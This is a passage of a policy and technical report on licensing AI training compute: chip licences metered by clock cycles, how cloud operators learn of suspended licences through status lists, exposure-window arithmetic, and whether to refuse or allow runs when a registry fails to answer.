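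The two designs could work together. A cloud operator could check the developer's licence before a run begins, and the chips could require their own licences. If the operator missed a suspension, the chips would still stop when their licences ran out.

### A licence measured in computation

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip licence that would act as a temporary password for a fixed amount of work. The chip would need a meter to count the work and a way to slow down or stop at the limit. The operator would then have to load a new licence.

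O'Gara and colleagues describe a detailed 2024 design by the researcher James Petrie that meters a chip's clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace everything it does. Petrie considers these cycles relatively easy to count and hard to tamper with, and a fair proxy for the arithmetic used in training. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a licence for a quadrillion cycles would last just under a week on a chip running continuously.

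The licence provider signs each licence with its private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that the owner can't alter. This prevents the owner from forging a licence. Each licence also names one chip by a permanent device number, so the owner can't copy it to others. Finally, licences carry a serial number that rises with each new one, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last it used. (It would also have to reject the same number a second time, or the owner could reload one licence indefinitely.)

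The chip must store the last serial number even without power. Otherwise, the owner could restart the chip and reuse an old licence. The design therefore depends on secure permanent memory, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might tamper with the mechanism while the power is off.

Rising serial numbers don't prevent an owner from stockpiling licences. If the provider has already issued numbers 8, 9 and 10, the owner can use all three in order, even if the authority withdraws its permission while the chip is still on number 8. The provider could issue only one licence at a time, but it would then need to know when the chip had used up the previous one, and it couldn't take the owner's word for this. It could also limit each chip to one week's worth of cycles per week, but a chip that stayed idle for three months would still accumulate about 13 weeks' worth.

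A clock-cycle meter also can't distinguish training from other work. If the authority stopped renewing a developer's licences because of a dangerous training run, the developer would soon be unable to use the same chips to serve its customers. O'Gara and colleagues list a more selective meter that counts the data passing between chips, because very large training runs need to move a lot of it. A chip that restricted only this traffic could still do small jobs, but running some large models for customers also depends on it.

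A scheme like this would require far more licences than the few dozen or few hundred that an authority might issue for training runs. If a company has 100,000 chips and each needs a new licence every week, the provider must issue one about every six seconds, which is a small load by Let's Encrypt's standards. But O'Gara and colleagues regard checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open problem, partly because the chips must do this without disrupting the work.

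### How much training a withdrawn licence still allows

The exposure window for a web certificate is a length of time. For an AI licence, the amount of computation the developer can still do may matter more. O'Gara and colleagues put the clusters used for frontier training at more than 100,000 H100 chips. Suppose a developer has exactly 100,000, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum for the kind of arithmetic common in training. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the authority withdraws its permission just after issuing a new set of licences, the developer can still do this much work:

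| Time covered by each licence | Operations still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With 30-day licences, a developer could complete a training run of about that size after losing its permission. With seven-day licences, it could complete about a quarter of such a run. Faster chips would raise all the figures in the table. The table also covers only a single set of licences, and a developer with a stock of unused ones could do proportionately more.

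O'Gara and colleagues don't recommend a licence size, but they observe that smaller licences need more frequent renewal, which has advantages and disadvantages for governance. The table shows the main advantage. The main disadvantage, as with short-lived web certificates, is that the chips couldn't keep running through as long a failure of the licence provider.

### Why expiry makes a better off switch than a stop signal

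The strongest argument for withdrawing chip licences through expiry is in a footnote to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The paper proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that holds an AI chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor controls everything that passes between the chip and the outside world, and can enforce rules, including the licence requirement. If someone tries to break in, the device erases its secret keys.

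The owner of such a chip ultimately controls what information reaches it, and can block a signed "stop" message from an authority. The chip can't distinguish a blocked message from one that nobody sent, so it keeps working. If the chip needs a new licence each week, the owner has to let messages through, because the chip stops when its current licence expires. The footnote concludes that expiry is "the only reliable way" to build a remote off switch.

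Langley had objected to soft-fail browsers for the same reason, and Rivest had proposed a similar remedy in 1998.

The argument holds for an owner who wants to keep the chip running, but it depends on two conditions. The enclosure must resist tampering by the owner, who has the device in its own building and plenty of time. The chip must also have a trustworthy way to tell when a licence has run out. If the licence ends on a set date, an owner who can turn back the chip's clock can keep the licence from expiring. A licence measured in clock cycles largely avoids this problem, because the chip uses up cycles whenever it computes.

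The risk that someone blocks a stop message arises mainly when developers own their chips. When a developer rents chips, the cloud operator controls the connection, and an operator that obeys the law would let the message through. The message could end a run within minutes, long before a weekly licence expired. An authority could reasonably use stop messages for speed and licence expiry as a backup in case somebody blocked them.

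Expiry alone works poorly for short suspensions. If an authority suspends a developer for ten days while it investigates an accident, and the developer's chips have licences with 20 days left, the chips keep running throughout the suspension. To enforce the suspension from its first day, the authority has to send a message that somebody is willing to act on. Lifting a suspension is easier, because the provider issues a new licence and nobody has to remove an entry from old copies of a revocation list.

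### Who can refuse a renewal

Several governments could share control of a flexHEG licence. The chip might require a signature from any one of them, from a majority, or from all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* discusses this choice in terms of who grants permission, but the choice also determines who can withdraw the licence.

If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* governments, the chip stops only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. Suppose there are five governments. If one signature is enough, all five have to refuse, so a developer needs only one friendly government to keep its chips running. If three must sign, three refusals stop the chips. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chips, including a rival that wants to hold the developer back.

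Governments might also want to prove to each other that they have stopped issuing licences. A licence is good evidence that a government granted permission, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that showing no licence exists is technically harder. Chips could refuse any licence that didn't appear in a shared log, much as browsers require most web certificates to be logged, but the log would reveal more about who was running what.

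### Work that is always allowed

An authority that can stop every chip by not renewing its licence has great power over their owners. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to limit this power with a baseline ruleset, which lists activities that the chip always permits, even after its licence or other rules have expired. The paper compares this ruleset to a "bill of rights" for computing.

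One candidate is work on a small cluster. The device would check that it was connected to only a limited number of other chips, and that the cluster's outside link was too slow for the cluster to join a larger one. People who want to do harm with a small amount of computing power can always get it elsewhere, so blocking these clusters would achieve little.

The other candidate is specific work that an authority has approved as safe. The authority might sign a particular AI model together with its safeguards, and chips could then run that model indefinitely without a licence. Most chips that serve the public could work this way, and their owners would apply for a licence only to develop something new. If a developer were suspended, its training would stop but its approved products would stay online. A failure at the licence provider would also do much less damage, which is relevant to deciding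 whether chips should stop when no renewal arrives.

The drawback is that the authority can't reliably reverse its decisions. People may discover how a model can be misused only long after its release, when the authority has already signed a permission that never expires and can't be revoked. Mistakes in the baseline rules are just as hard to correct. The device can require its owner to install updates to its other rules, for example every three months, by refusing to operate without them. But an owner who likes a loophole in the baseline can decline the update and fall back on the old baseline. The authority would therefore have to keep the list of permanently approved work short, and perhaps approve most models for only a year or two at a time.

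### How close the hardware is

Parts of this technology are already in use. Many personal computers have Secure Boot, which checks the signature on the startup software before running it. Intel has sold licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. However, O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licences for AI chips as at an early stage.

Intel's customers are a fairly easy test, because few companies would risk their relationship with a supplier to steal a processor feature. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from Aarne and colleagues with three groups of attackers: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who don't mind being caught. A developer with billions of dollars invested in a suspended training run would probably belong at least in the middle group. Engineers designed most existing components for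 other purposes, often to protect a computer's user from outsiders, but in a licensing scheme the user may be the attacker.

New hardware would also take years to reach data centres. O'Gara and colleagues expect any significant change to a chip's design to take several years to reach production, and manufacturers are meanwhile selling large numbers of chips without the mechanism. A developer whose licensed chips had stopped working could switch to these older chips if it had enough of them. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, might allow a simpler licence check on some existing chips, but owners could probably bypass it more easily. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that early versions of its design will compromise on security too.

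### Questions about currency

The proposals explain how to recognise a genuine licence in much more detail than how to tell whether it is still in force. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much work each licence should allow and who should issue it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives three months as an example of the time between software updates, but gives no period for operating licences. If licences also lasted three months, the 100,000-chip developer could do three reportable training runs after losing its permission.

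A cloud operator that checks a licence itself would also need a limit on how old its information may be. Li and Feigenbaum's rule requires somebody to choose this limit, *d*. An operator might check a licence once, on the day a three-month run begins, or every hour until the run ends. Only hourly checks would catch a suspension during the run. US export rules offer no model for them because they have no procedure for checking a customer's licence.

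An authority might also change a licence without withdrawing it. BIS can revise an export licence or revoke part of it, and an AI regulator might lower the permitted size of a training run or bar a developer from using one kind of training data. The web's status systems were not built to report such changes, since a certificate is either revoked or not. An operator told only that a licence is "valid" could keep applying the old terms. The registry would have to send the current terms as well, or revoke the licence and issue a new one.

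Finally, somebody has to decide what happens to a half-trained model when its licence is suspended. Developers regularly save a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that they can resume after a fault. If the weights can leave the licensed chips, a suspended developer could copy them and continue training on chips that don't check for a licence. The flexHEG design could prevent this by encrypting the weights so that only approved devices could read them. If a suspension order mentioned only computing power, a cloud operator without such hardware would have to decide whether to let the developer download its files.

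## How a cloud operator could learn that a licence is suspended

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud operator for a three-month training run, and the licensing authority suspends the developer's licence in the fifth week. The operator can stop the run within minutes, but only if it knows about the suspension. The web's methods suggest four ways to find out. The operator could ask the registry about this one licence at each check, or regularly download the status of every licence. It could require the developer to provide a recent statement of the licence's status, signed by the registry. Or the authority could issue licences that last only a few days, and decline to renew this one.

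### Four ways to find out

Asking the registry for a licence's status works like OCSP, except that a registry serving a handful of operators could sign a new reply to each request, with a nonce to prevent replay. An operator that asked every hour would normally learn of a suspension within an hour.

The hourly queries would also show the registry when a run started and stopped. On the web, that kind of leak was a drawback of OCSP, but here it is useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer can split its work among several cloud providers. A developer with a licence for one run could show it to four operators at once, and each would find it valid. A registry that received queries from all four would detect that the licence was being used in several places.

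An operator that downloads the full list on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has a licensed customer, reveals nothing about training. The authority would then need another way to detect one licence being used in four places. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

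Having the developer bring the statement is equivalent to stapling. The registry learns that the developer wants a statement, but not where the developer will use it. During a long run, the developer would have to supply a new statement whenever the old one expired, but its software could do this automatically.

If licences last only days, a current licence is itself recent evidence that it has not been suspended. The registry could easily keep up with renewals. If 10,000 holders each renewed every 72 hours, it would sign about one licence every 26 seconds. But a suspended developer could keep training until its current licence expired.

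| Design | Who could block or delay the news | What the registry learns | How long a suspension can go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator asks each time | The operator, or an attacker who cuts it off from the registry | Who is training, where and when | Until the next check |
| Operator downloads the full list | The operator, or someone who supplies old copies | That the operator fetched a list | Until the old list expires |
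| Developer brings a signed statement | The developer, by using an old statement | That the developer wants to prove its status | Until the statement expires |
| Licences last for days | Nobody, once the authority stops renewing | That the developer is renewing | Until the licence expires |

The last column assumes that the operator keeps checking during the run, and stops the work if it has no current evidence.

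The authority could also tell operators directly that a licence is suspended. For digital money issued by a central bank, *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* (Rafiee and Hupel, 2025) similarly recommends telling verifiers directly about a compromised certificate instead of using CRLs or OCSP, because the verifiers are known in advance and the central bank controls most of them. The bank can also disconnect a dishonest payment company.

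A licensing authority doesn't control cloud operators in that way, but it can ask each one to acknowledge a suspension. If an operator hasn't replied after ten minutes, an official can call. The missing acknowledgement would alert the authority to a problem, which is an advantage over sending a stop message to a chip whose owner may block it. Direct notice would probably be the fastest method on most days, but the operator would still need a list of suspended licences or an expiry date on each licence in case an engineer overlooked the message.

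### Every licence in 2.5 kB

Full revocation lists were too large to be practical for browsers, but a full list of AI licences would be small. Two bits per licence are enough to record whether it is valid, suspended or revoked. A list of 10,000 licences, a generous estimate, would therefore take up 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kB, plus a signature and some dates. Firefox's full set of revocation data is about 1,600 times as large. An operator could fetch the licence list every minute and download less than 4 MB a day.

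Two recent standards define lists of this kind for digital credentials, such as employee passes and electronic driving licences. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) became a finished standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in May 2025. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs. In November 2026 it was still a draft, but the IETF had approved it and editors were preparing it for publication.

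Under both standards, each credential contains the web address of a list and a position on it. In the IETF version with two bits per entry, 00 means valid, 01 means revoked (the draft's word is "invalid") and 10 means suspended. Four licences fit in one byte, which a computer fills from the right. Suppose the first byte is

01 00 10 00.

Licence 0 has the rightmost pair, 00, so it is valid. Licence 1 is suspended, licence 2 is valid, and licence 3 is revoked. If the authority reinstates licence 1, it changes that licence's pair to 00 in the next list. The W3C standard counts from the left, and a program that counted that way here would treat licence 0 as revoked and licence 3 as valid. Both standards include a warning to programmers about this kind of mistake.

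Under the W3C standard, each credential normally points to one list entry for revocation and a separate one for suspension. This is clearer than certificateHold, which put suspended certificates on the revocation list. The standard requires each list to be at least 16 KB, with room for 131,072 one-bit entries, so that an individual holder is harder to single out. Two lists of that size would total 32 KB before compression, which is trivial for a cloud operator.

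These formats can also signal that an authority has changed a licence without withdrawing it. A W3C list can mark a credential with "refresh", meaning that an updated version is available, or carry messages the issuer defines. The IETF draft leaves the bit pair 11 for each application to define, and a registry could use it for "fetch the new terms". Operators would have to agree on what to do with a run until they had those terms. "Refresh" doesn't invalidate the old credential, so it would be a poor choice for an authority that had just halved the permitted size of a run.

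Both standards also let a registry provide old lists on request, which would help anyone investigating a past run. Looker and colleagues advise against offering this without a strong reason, because it makes it easier to compile a holder's history. For AI licences, the need to investigate past runs seems a strong enough reason, although the registry could restrict old lists to investigators.

The current list also reveals a suspension to any operator that has seen the licence and knows its position, although random positions make it hard for strangers to tell whose licence has changed. Some operators have ties to AI developers, so a competitor might learn of a suspension within the hour. This would matter little if the authority planned to announce suspensions anyway. Looker and colleagues warn that marking a credential as suspended discloses more than marking it invalid, and suggest considering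 revocation and reissue instead.

### Copies from any mirror

Because the registry signs the list, an operator can download it from a mirror, which is a copy hosted by another company or government. An attacker would have to take every mirror offline to stop operators from getting the list. As with CRLs, though, a dishonest or broken mirror could supply an old list.

Software updates have the same weakness. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page from a project that designs secure update systems, describes two relevant attacks. In a rollback attack, someone supplies a file older than one the user has already seen. In a freeze attack, someone keeps supplying the same file so that the user never learns of a newer one. An operator would need four pieces of information to guard against rollback, freeze and forgery attacks.

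| On the list | What the operator checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The registry made it | A mirror changing "suspended" to "valid" |
| Issue time | The list is recent enough for the operator's rules | Using a list older than the authority allows |
| Expiry time | It hasn't passed | A mirror supplying the same list for ever |
| Sequence number | It is no lower than the last one seen | Going back to an earlier list |

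Suppose the registry issues a list every hour, and each list expires after four hours. It issues list 500 at 09:00, suspends the developer at 09:20, and issues list 501, which shows the suspension, at 10:00. An operator that has seen list 501 will reject list 500 if a mirror serves it later. An operator that has seen only list 500 can't tell from the file that a newer one exists. But it knows the registry publishes hourly, so by 10:30 it should suspect a problem and try another mirror, and list 500 expires at 13:00 in any case.

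The operator can query several mirrors and use the valid list with the highest number, so only one mirror needs to be honest. The operator must also keep a permanent record of the last number it saw. Otherwise, a server restored from a backup might accept an old list, such as list 500, again.

Comparing issue times would catch most rollbacks too, but a sequence number would also show how many lists an operator has missed. If two operators hold different lists with the same number, they have evidence that the registry made a mistake or that someone has stolen its key. CRLs have such a number, but neither of the newer standards defines one. Looker and colleagues allow a registry to add its own information to the signed file, which could include a sequence number.

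Rising list numbers also create a risk, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. A thief with the registry's key could issue a list with the highest possible number, and operators would then reject every later genuine list as old. They would need an agreed way to reset the count, perhaps when the authority replaced the key. A registry that signs a list every hour also has to keep a key on a machine in constant use, where it is easier to steal. The Update Framework recommends placing little trust in such keys and requiring several signatures. Operators might accept a list only if two separate offices had signed it, though this would add another office that could delay publication.

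The expiry time also needs care. Looker and colleagues give a sample list with issue and expiry times 604.8 million seconds apart, which is about 19 years. The same number of milliseconds is exactly one week, so the sample probably mixes up the units. A registry that made this mistake would let operators rely on one old list for 19 years. Looker and colleagues recommend that software set its own limits on these values. An operator could refuse any list more than four hours old, whatever its stated expiry time.

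### Operators that would rather not know

An operator that stops a large run loses a lot of revenue, so it may prefer not to hear about a suspension. US export law already deals with a similar temptation. Some of its requirements depend on what a company knows about its customer and the customer's plans, as BIS's guidance in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains. A company might therefore try to know as little as possible. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. Exporters must also ask questions when there are warning signs.

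An AI licensing rule could be stricter, because a licence's status is much easier to check than a customer's intentions. The law could require every operator to hold a current list and treat the operator as knowing what is on it. An operator that hadn't checked the list would then be as liable as one that saw a suspension and kept serving the customer.

The authority would still need evidence that operators were receiving and using the lists. An operator could return a signed receipt for each list, giving its sequence number. If an operator's last receipt was for list 480 and the registry had reached 501, an official could call to ask why. A receipt would prove only that the list arrived, not that the system which assigns chips to customers used it.

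A log of checks would be more informative. Each time the operator started or continued a licensed run, its software would record the licence, the list number, the status, the time and the number of chips. To make the log harder to rewrite later, each entry could include a hash of the previous one, and the operator could send the latest hash to the authority every day. Changing an old entry would then change every later hash, so the log would no longer match what the authority had received. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes that cloud providers log all access, with regular audits and automated cross-checks.

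A log that nobody can alter may still have been false from the start, because an operator could leave a run out of it or record training as something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it likely that a data centre could fake a basic record of its chip use, because nobody reruns the work to check. The paper also describes much fuller records that contain everything an inspector would need to repeat the training. These would include the developer's most valuable secrets, so developers would presumably resist handing them over.

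Auditors could compare the log with records that the operator keeps for other reasons. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a cloud provider calculates each customer's total computation from its allocation logs and bills, then checks that these totals account for all the chip time it sold. An auditor looking for breaches of a suspension could search for chip time billed to the developer after the operator received list 501. The operator could not easily hide that chip time, because it has to bill the developer to be paid. But they propose reports only twice a year, so an auditor might discover a breach months after the run had finished.

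Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective, but they haven't tested that judgement. They acknowledge that companies can falsify documents and that physical visits can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

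The authority could also run its own test, much as Huston did with his own certificate. It could license a fictitious developer, rent some chips, suspend the licence and time how long the operator took to react. This would reveal broken software and careless staff, but not an operator that enforced suspensions against small customers and ignored them for its largest one.

Evidence from outside the operator's records would be harder to fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that record chips' power use or the data passing between them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. A power meter could contradict a log that showed a machine as idle, though it can't show whether a busy machine is training a model or simulating the weather. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around the devices until researchers have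 developed them much further. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but they depend on how many employees know about a breach and how loyal they are. Outside evidence would matter most where a developer runs its own data centre and keeps the log itself.

### How much training fits into the delay

The exposure window for a suspension has three parts:

exposure window = decision delay + publication delay + list lifetime.

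The decision delay runs from the event that justifies a suspension to the authority's decision. The publication delay runs from the decision to the last list that still shows the licence as valid. The list lifetime is how long an operator can keep using that list. In the earlier example, the authority decided at 09:20 and had signed the last list showing the licence as valid at 09:00, so there was no publication delay. If officials had taken an hour to enter the decision in the registry, the 10:00 list would still have shown the licence as valid, and an operator could have relied on it until 14:00.

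For the other designs, the last term is either the time until the next check or the lifetime of the developer's statement or licence. The formula also assumes that the operator stops the run immediately. If the operator's software compares running jobs with the list only once an hour, the delay can be up to an hour longer.

The 100,000-chip cluster used above to compare chip licences performs about 1.4 × 10²³ operations an hour at 40% of its peak speed. The table is based on an assumed publication delay of one hour, and its last column adds three days for the authority to decide.

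| Design | Hours after the decision | Operations after the decision | Operations including a three-day decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator asks every hour | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| List valid for 4 hours | 1 + 4 = 5 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Statement valid for 24 hours | 1 + 24 = 25 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Licence valid for 160 hours | 1 + 160 = 161 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

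The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This cluster would reach that threshold in about 69 hours. A developer with a new 160-hour licence could therefore lose its permission and still train a model from scratch with more than twice that many operations. With a four-hour list, it could perform about 7% of the threshold number after the decision.

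A developer suspended in the fifth week of a run would already have passed the threshold many times over, so the comparison doesn't measure how much danger the extra hours add. That danger depends on what the model can already do. The figures also vary with the assumptions, including how heavily the customer uses the chips. An operator that can't measure this use has to estimate it from the bill or the power consumption, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. Actual use might be 30% or 50% of peak speed.

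Most of the exposure with a 160-hour licence comes from the licence's lifetime, but with a list valid for a few hours, nearly all of it comes from the time the authority takes to decide. CAs were often slow to withdraw certificates even when they had a fixed deadline. Cutting the list's lifetime from four hours to one would reduce the exposure by about 4 × 10²³ operations, while deciding a day sooner would reduce it by eight times as much. Because the authority can lift a suspension, it could reasonably suspend a developer on the first serious evidence and finish the investigation afterwards.

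## Whether to refuse or allow when the registry does not answer

Suppose an operator's last status list expires at 13:00 and no mirror has a newer one. A developer is using 100,000 of the operator's chips for a licensed training run. The licence was valid on the last list, but the authority may have suspended it since. The operator can stop the run (hard-fail), let it continue (soft-fail), or let it continue for a fixed time and then stop it.

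### The case for allowing the work

Status services often fail for ordinary reasons. In the 2018 stapling study, about 1.7% of certificate status requests failed. Sullivan reports that one CA twice lost a large amount of data between January and May 2017, after which its responder kept returning "try later" to many requests. He thinks CAs specialise in trust and accountability and don't necessarily know how to keep a service running. A licensing authority would probably have the same weakness, since it would mostly hire people who can judge whether a training run is safe.

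Stopping a run is expensive, and most of the developers affected by an outage would have done nothing wrong. If a chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), 100,000 chips cost $200,000 an hour, and a three-day outage wastes about $14 million. The developer could resume from its saved weights but would lose the three days.

Hard-fail also makes the registry a more attractive target. If an outage could stop every licensed run in the world, a criminal might cause one for ransom, and a government might cause one to slow its rivals. The state that hosts the registry could order it to shut down. Even under soft-fail, Apple's slow server in 2020 disrupted Macs around the world for hours.

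### The case for refusing

Under soft-fail, a suspended developer benefits if the operator gets no answer from the registry, which was Langley's objection to soft-fail in browsers. Even a developer that doesn't own the data centre could block the answer by flooding the registry with traffic or bribing one of the operator's engineers, or it could wait for an ordinary outage.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" in their principles for protecting information in computers. Under this principle, a system should deny access unless it finds explicit permission. They argued that a fault in such a system tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If a system instead admits everyone except those on a list of exclusions, a fault tends to let in someone who should have been kept out, which can go unnoticed.

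Refusing when the registry does not answer would reveal faults sooner than allowing would. The web's experience supports this, since soft-fail browsers, which accepted certificates when the CAs' responders did not answer, hid faults in those responders for years. An honest developer whose run had stopped would report it within minutes. But faster detection doesn't settle how many wrongful refusals a regulator should tolerate, and with AI licences each one could cost millions.

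### Allowing for a fixed time

As a compromise, the operator could rely on the last good status for a grace period and then refuse. Most of the outages in the 2018 study lasted a couple of hours, so a 24-hour limit would let runs continue through nearly all of them. A suspended developer that blocked news of its suspension would gain at most a day.

That day counts towards the exposure window. If the operator could continue for 20 hours after a four-hour list expired, a suspended developer could train for up to 25 hours after the authority's decision, instead of five.

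The authority could get the same result by issuing lists valid for 24 hours. A separate grace period is better because the operator learns that something is wrong when the list expires after four hours. The operator can then call the authority and stop accepting new work while existing runs continue.

The grace period should start from the time the registry issued the last good list. If it started when the operator downloaded the list, someone could extend it by supplying the same list again.

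### How likely is it that the licence is suspended?

The operator has to judge whether a missing answer is a sign of suspension. Let *s* be the share of licences that are suspended, *a* the chance that the operator gets no answer about a valid licence, and *b* the chance that it gets no answer about a suspended one. Of all licences, a fraction *sb* are suspended and unanswered, and a fraction (1 − *s*)*a* are valid and unanswered. If the operator gets no answer, the chance that the licence is suspended is therefore

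*p* = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)*a*).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 licences, or 1%, are suspended. If checks fail at the web's rate of 1.7%, the operator gets no answer for about 168 of the 9,900 valid licences. If suspended developers can't interfere, it also gets no answer for about two of the suspended ones, so a missing answer doesn't change the 1% chance that a licence is suspended. If every suspended developer blocks the check, all 100 suspended licences go unanswered, and the chance rises to 100 out of 268, or about 37%.

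If the registry improves until it fails to answer only 0.01% of checks on valid licences, about one check on a valid licence goes unanswered, alongside the 100 on suspended licences. The chance that an unanswered check is for a suspended licence then rises to 99%.

To choose a rule, the authority also has to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a valid run for an hour, and *H* the expected harm from letting a suspended one continue for an hour. Refusing is better on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

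*H*/*C* > (1 − *s*)*a* / (*sb*).

The table keeps *s* at 1%.

| No answer for a valid licence (*a*) | No answer for a suspended one (*b*) | Chance of suspension (*p*) | Refuse if *H*/*C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1.7% | 1% | 99 |
| 1.7% | 10% | 5.6% | 17 |
| 1.7% | 100% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 99 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 91% | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

If stopping the run costs $200,000 an hour, a ratio of 99 means that refusing is worthwhile only if the expected harm from an hour of training under a suspended licence exceeds about $20 million. At a ratio of 1.7 the threshold is about $340,000, and at 0.01 it is $2,000. Nobody knows the real harm. Someone who thought that each hour carried a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would estimate the expected harm at $1 million an hour, or 5 times the cost of stopping. That person would refuse in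 the third row but allow in the second.

A missing answer from a more reliable registry is stronger evidence of suspension only if suspended developers can still block the check. In the fourth row they can't, so the chance of suspension stays at 1% even though the registry almost never fails. Adding mirrors would probably reduce both *a* and *b*, which would still help because operators would face the decision less often.

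These figures depend on the assumptions that each failure is independent and that the operator knows nothing else about the developer. The 1.7% comes from web responders and may be too low, the 1% share of suspended licences is invented, and *b* is a guess.

The operator's rule also affects *b*. If operators always refuse when they get no answer, a suspended developer gains nothing by blocking the check, so it won't try. Nearly all the runs that operators stop will then belong to honest developers. An official reading the records might conclude that hard-fail catches no suspended developers and switch to soft-fail, which would give them a reason to start blocking the check.

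To compare the rules fairly, the authority should estimate *b* under soft-fail and *a* under hard-fail, since hard-fail gives saboteurs more reason to attack the registry. If sabotage raised *a* from 0.01% to 1% and suspended developers could always block checks under soft-fail, the threshold would be about 1 instead of 0.01.

### Starting, enlarging and continuing a run

The 1% figure suits a licence that the operator has never checked. It is much too high for a run whose licence was valid an hour ago, because the authority would have had to suspend the licence within that hour. If the authority suspends one licence in 20 each year, the chance that it suspends a particular licence in any given hour is about six in a million.

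How long the registry has failed to answer also matters, because long ordinary outages are rarer than short ones. The next table assumes that the operator checks every hour, that any suspension by the authority came in the hour after the last good answer, and that a suspended developer can block every later check. The values in the second column are also assumed.

| Time without an answer | Chance of an ordinary failure this long | Chance of suspension | Refuse if *H*/*C* is above |
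|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0.06% | 1,750 |
| 4 hours | 0.1% | 0.6% | 175 |
| 24 hours | 0.01% | 5.4% | 18 |
| 72 hours | 0.001% | 36% | 1.8 |

This is the best argument for a grace period. In the first hour, a missing answer almost certainly has an innocent cause, and stopping the run would make sense only if the possible harm were enormous. After three days, the case for refusing is about as strong as for an unfamiliar licence in the third row of the previous table. A developer that expected to be suspended might block checks early, which would make a missing answer in the first hours more suspicious than the table indicates.

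New runs deserve stricter treatment than runs already under way. A developer that hasn't started can usually wait a day, and loses less by waiting than one whose chips are already running. A suspended developer also has a strong reason to apply during an outage, so the share of suspended licences among those presented then could be well above 1%.

A request to enlarge a run falls in between. The operator can refuse the extra chips and let the run continue at its present size, so the developer loses only the speed-up. If operators granted these requests during an outage, a developer could start with 1,000 chips, wait for an outage and ask for 99,000 more. Work that an authority has permanently approved under a baseline ruleset wouldn't need a current licence and could continue throughout the outage.

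### One licence or all of them

If the registry answers about every licence except one, a general outage can't be the cause. The operator should try another route and call the authority. If neither works, the operator has good grounds to stop the run.

If the registry stops answering about all licences, the operator learns little about any one of them. Suppose there are 200 licences and two are suspended. Refusing them all would stop 198 developers with valid licences to stop the two without. One of those two may have caused the outage, but the operator can't tell which developer it was.

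When operators download a full list, a failure always affects every licence an operator checks, so the useful comparison is with other operators. An operator that can't reach any mirror can copy the signed list from a competitor. If every other operator has list 501 and one still relies on list 500, that operator either has a serious fault or is using the old list to keep a customer whose licence has been revoked.

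During a general outage, the authority could also call each operator and read out any new suspensions. Someone could impersonate the authority on such a call to stop a rival's run, so the operator should call back on a number it already has.

### Internet routing accepts missing data

The networks that make up the internet announce to each other which addresses they can reach. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or to intercept traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) helps prevent this by letting the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce it. Other networks download these statements in advance and check the announcements they receive against them.

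*BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) defines three possible results for an announcement. It is "valid" if a signed statement authorises it, "invalid" if there are statements about its addresses but none authorises it, and "not found" if there are no statements about its addresses.

Bush (2014), in *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)*, advises networks to avoid invalid routes but to keep using "not found" ones at a lower preference, because he expected coverage to stay incomplete for a long time. Coverage was still incomplete in February 2026, when 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 2.0% were invalid and 37.7% were not found, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). A network that refused every route without a signed statement would have lost more than a third of IPv4 routes.

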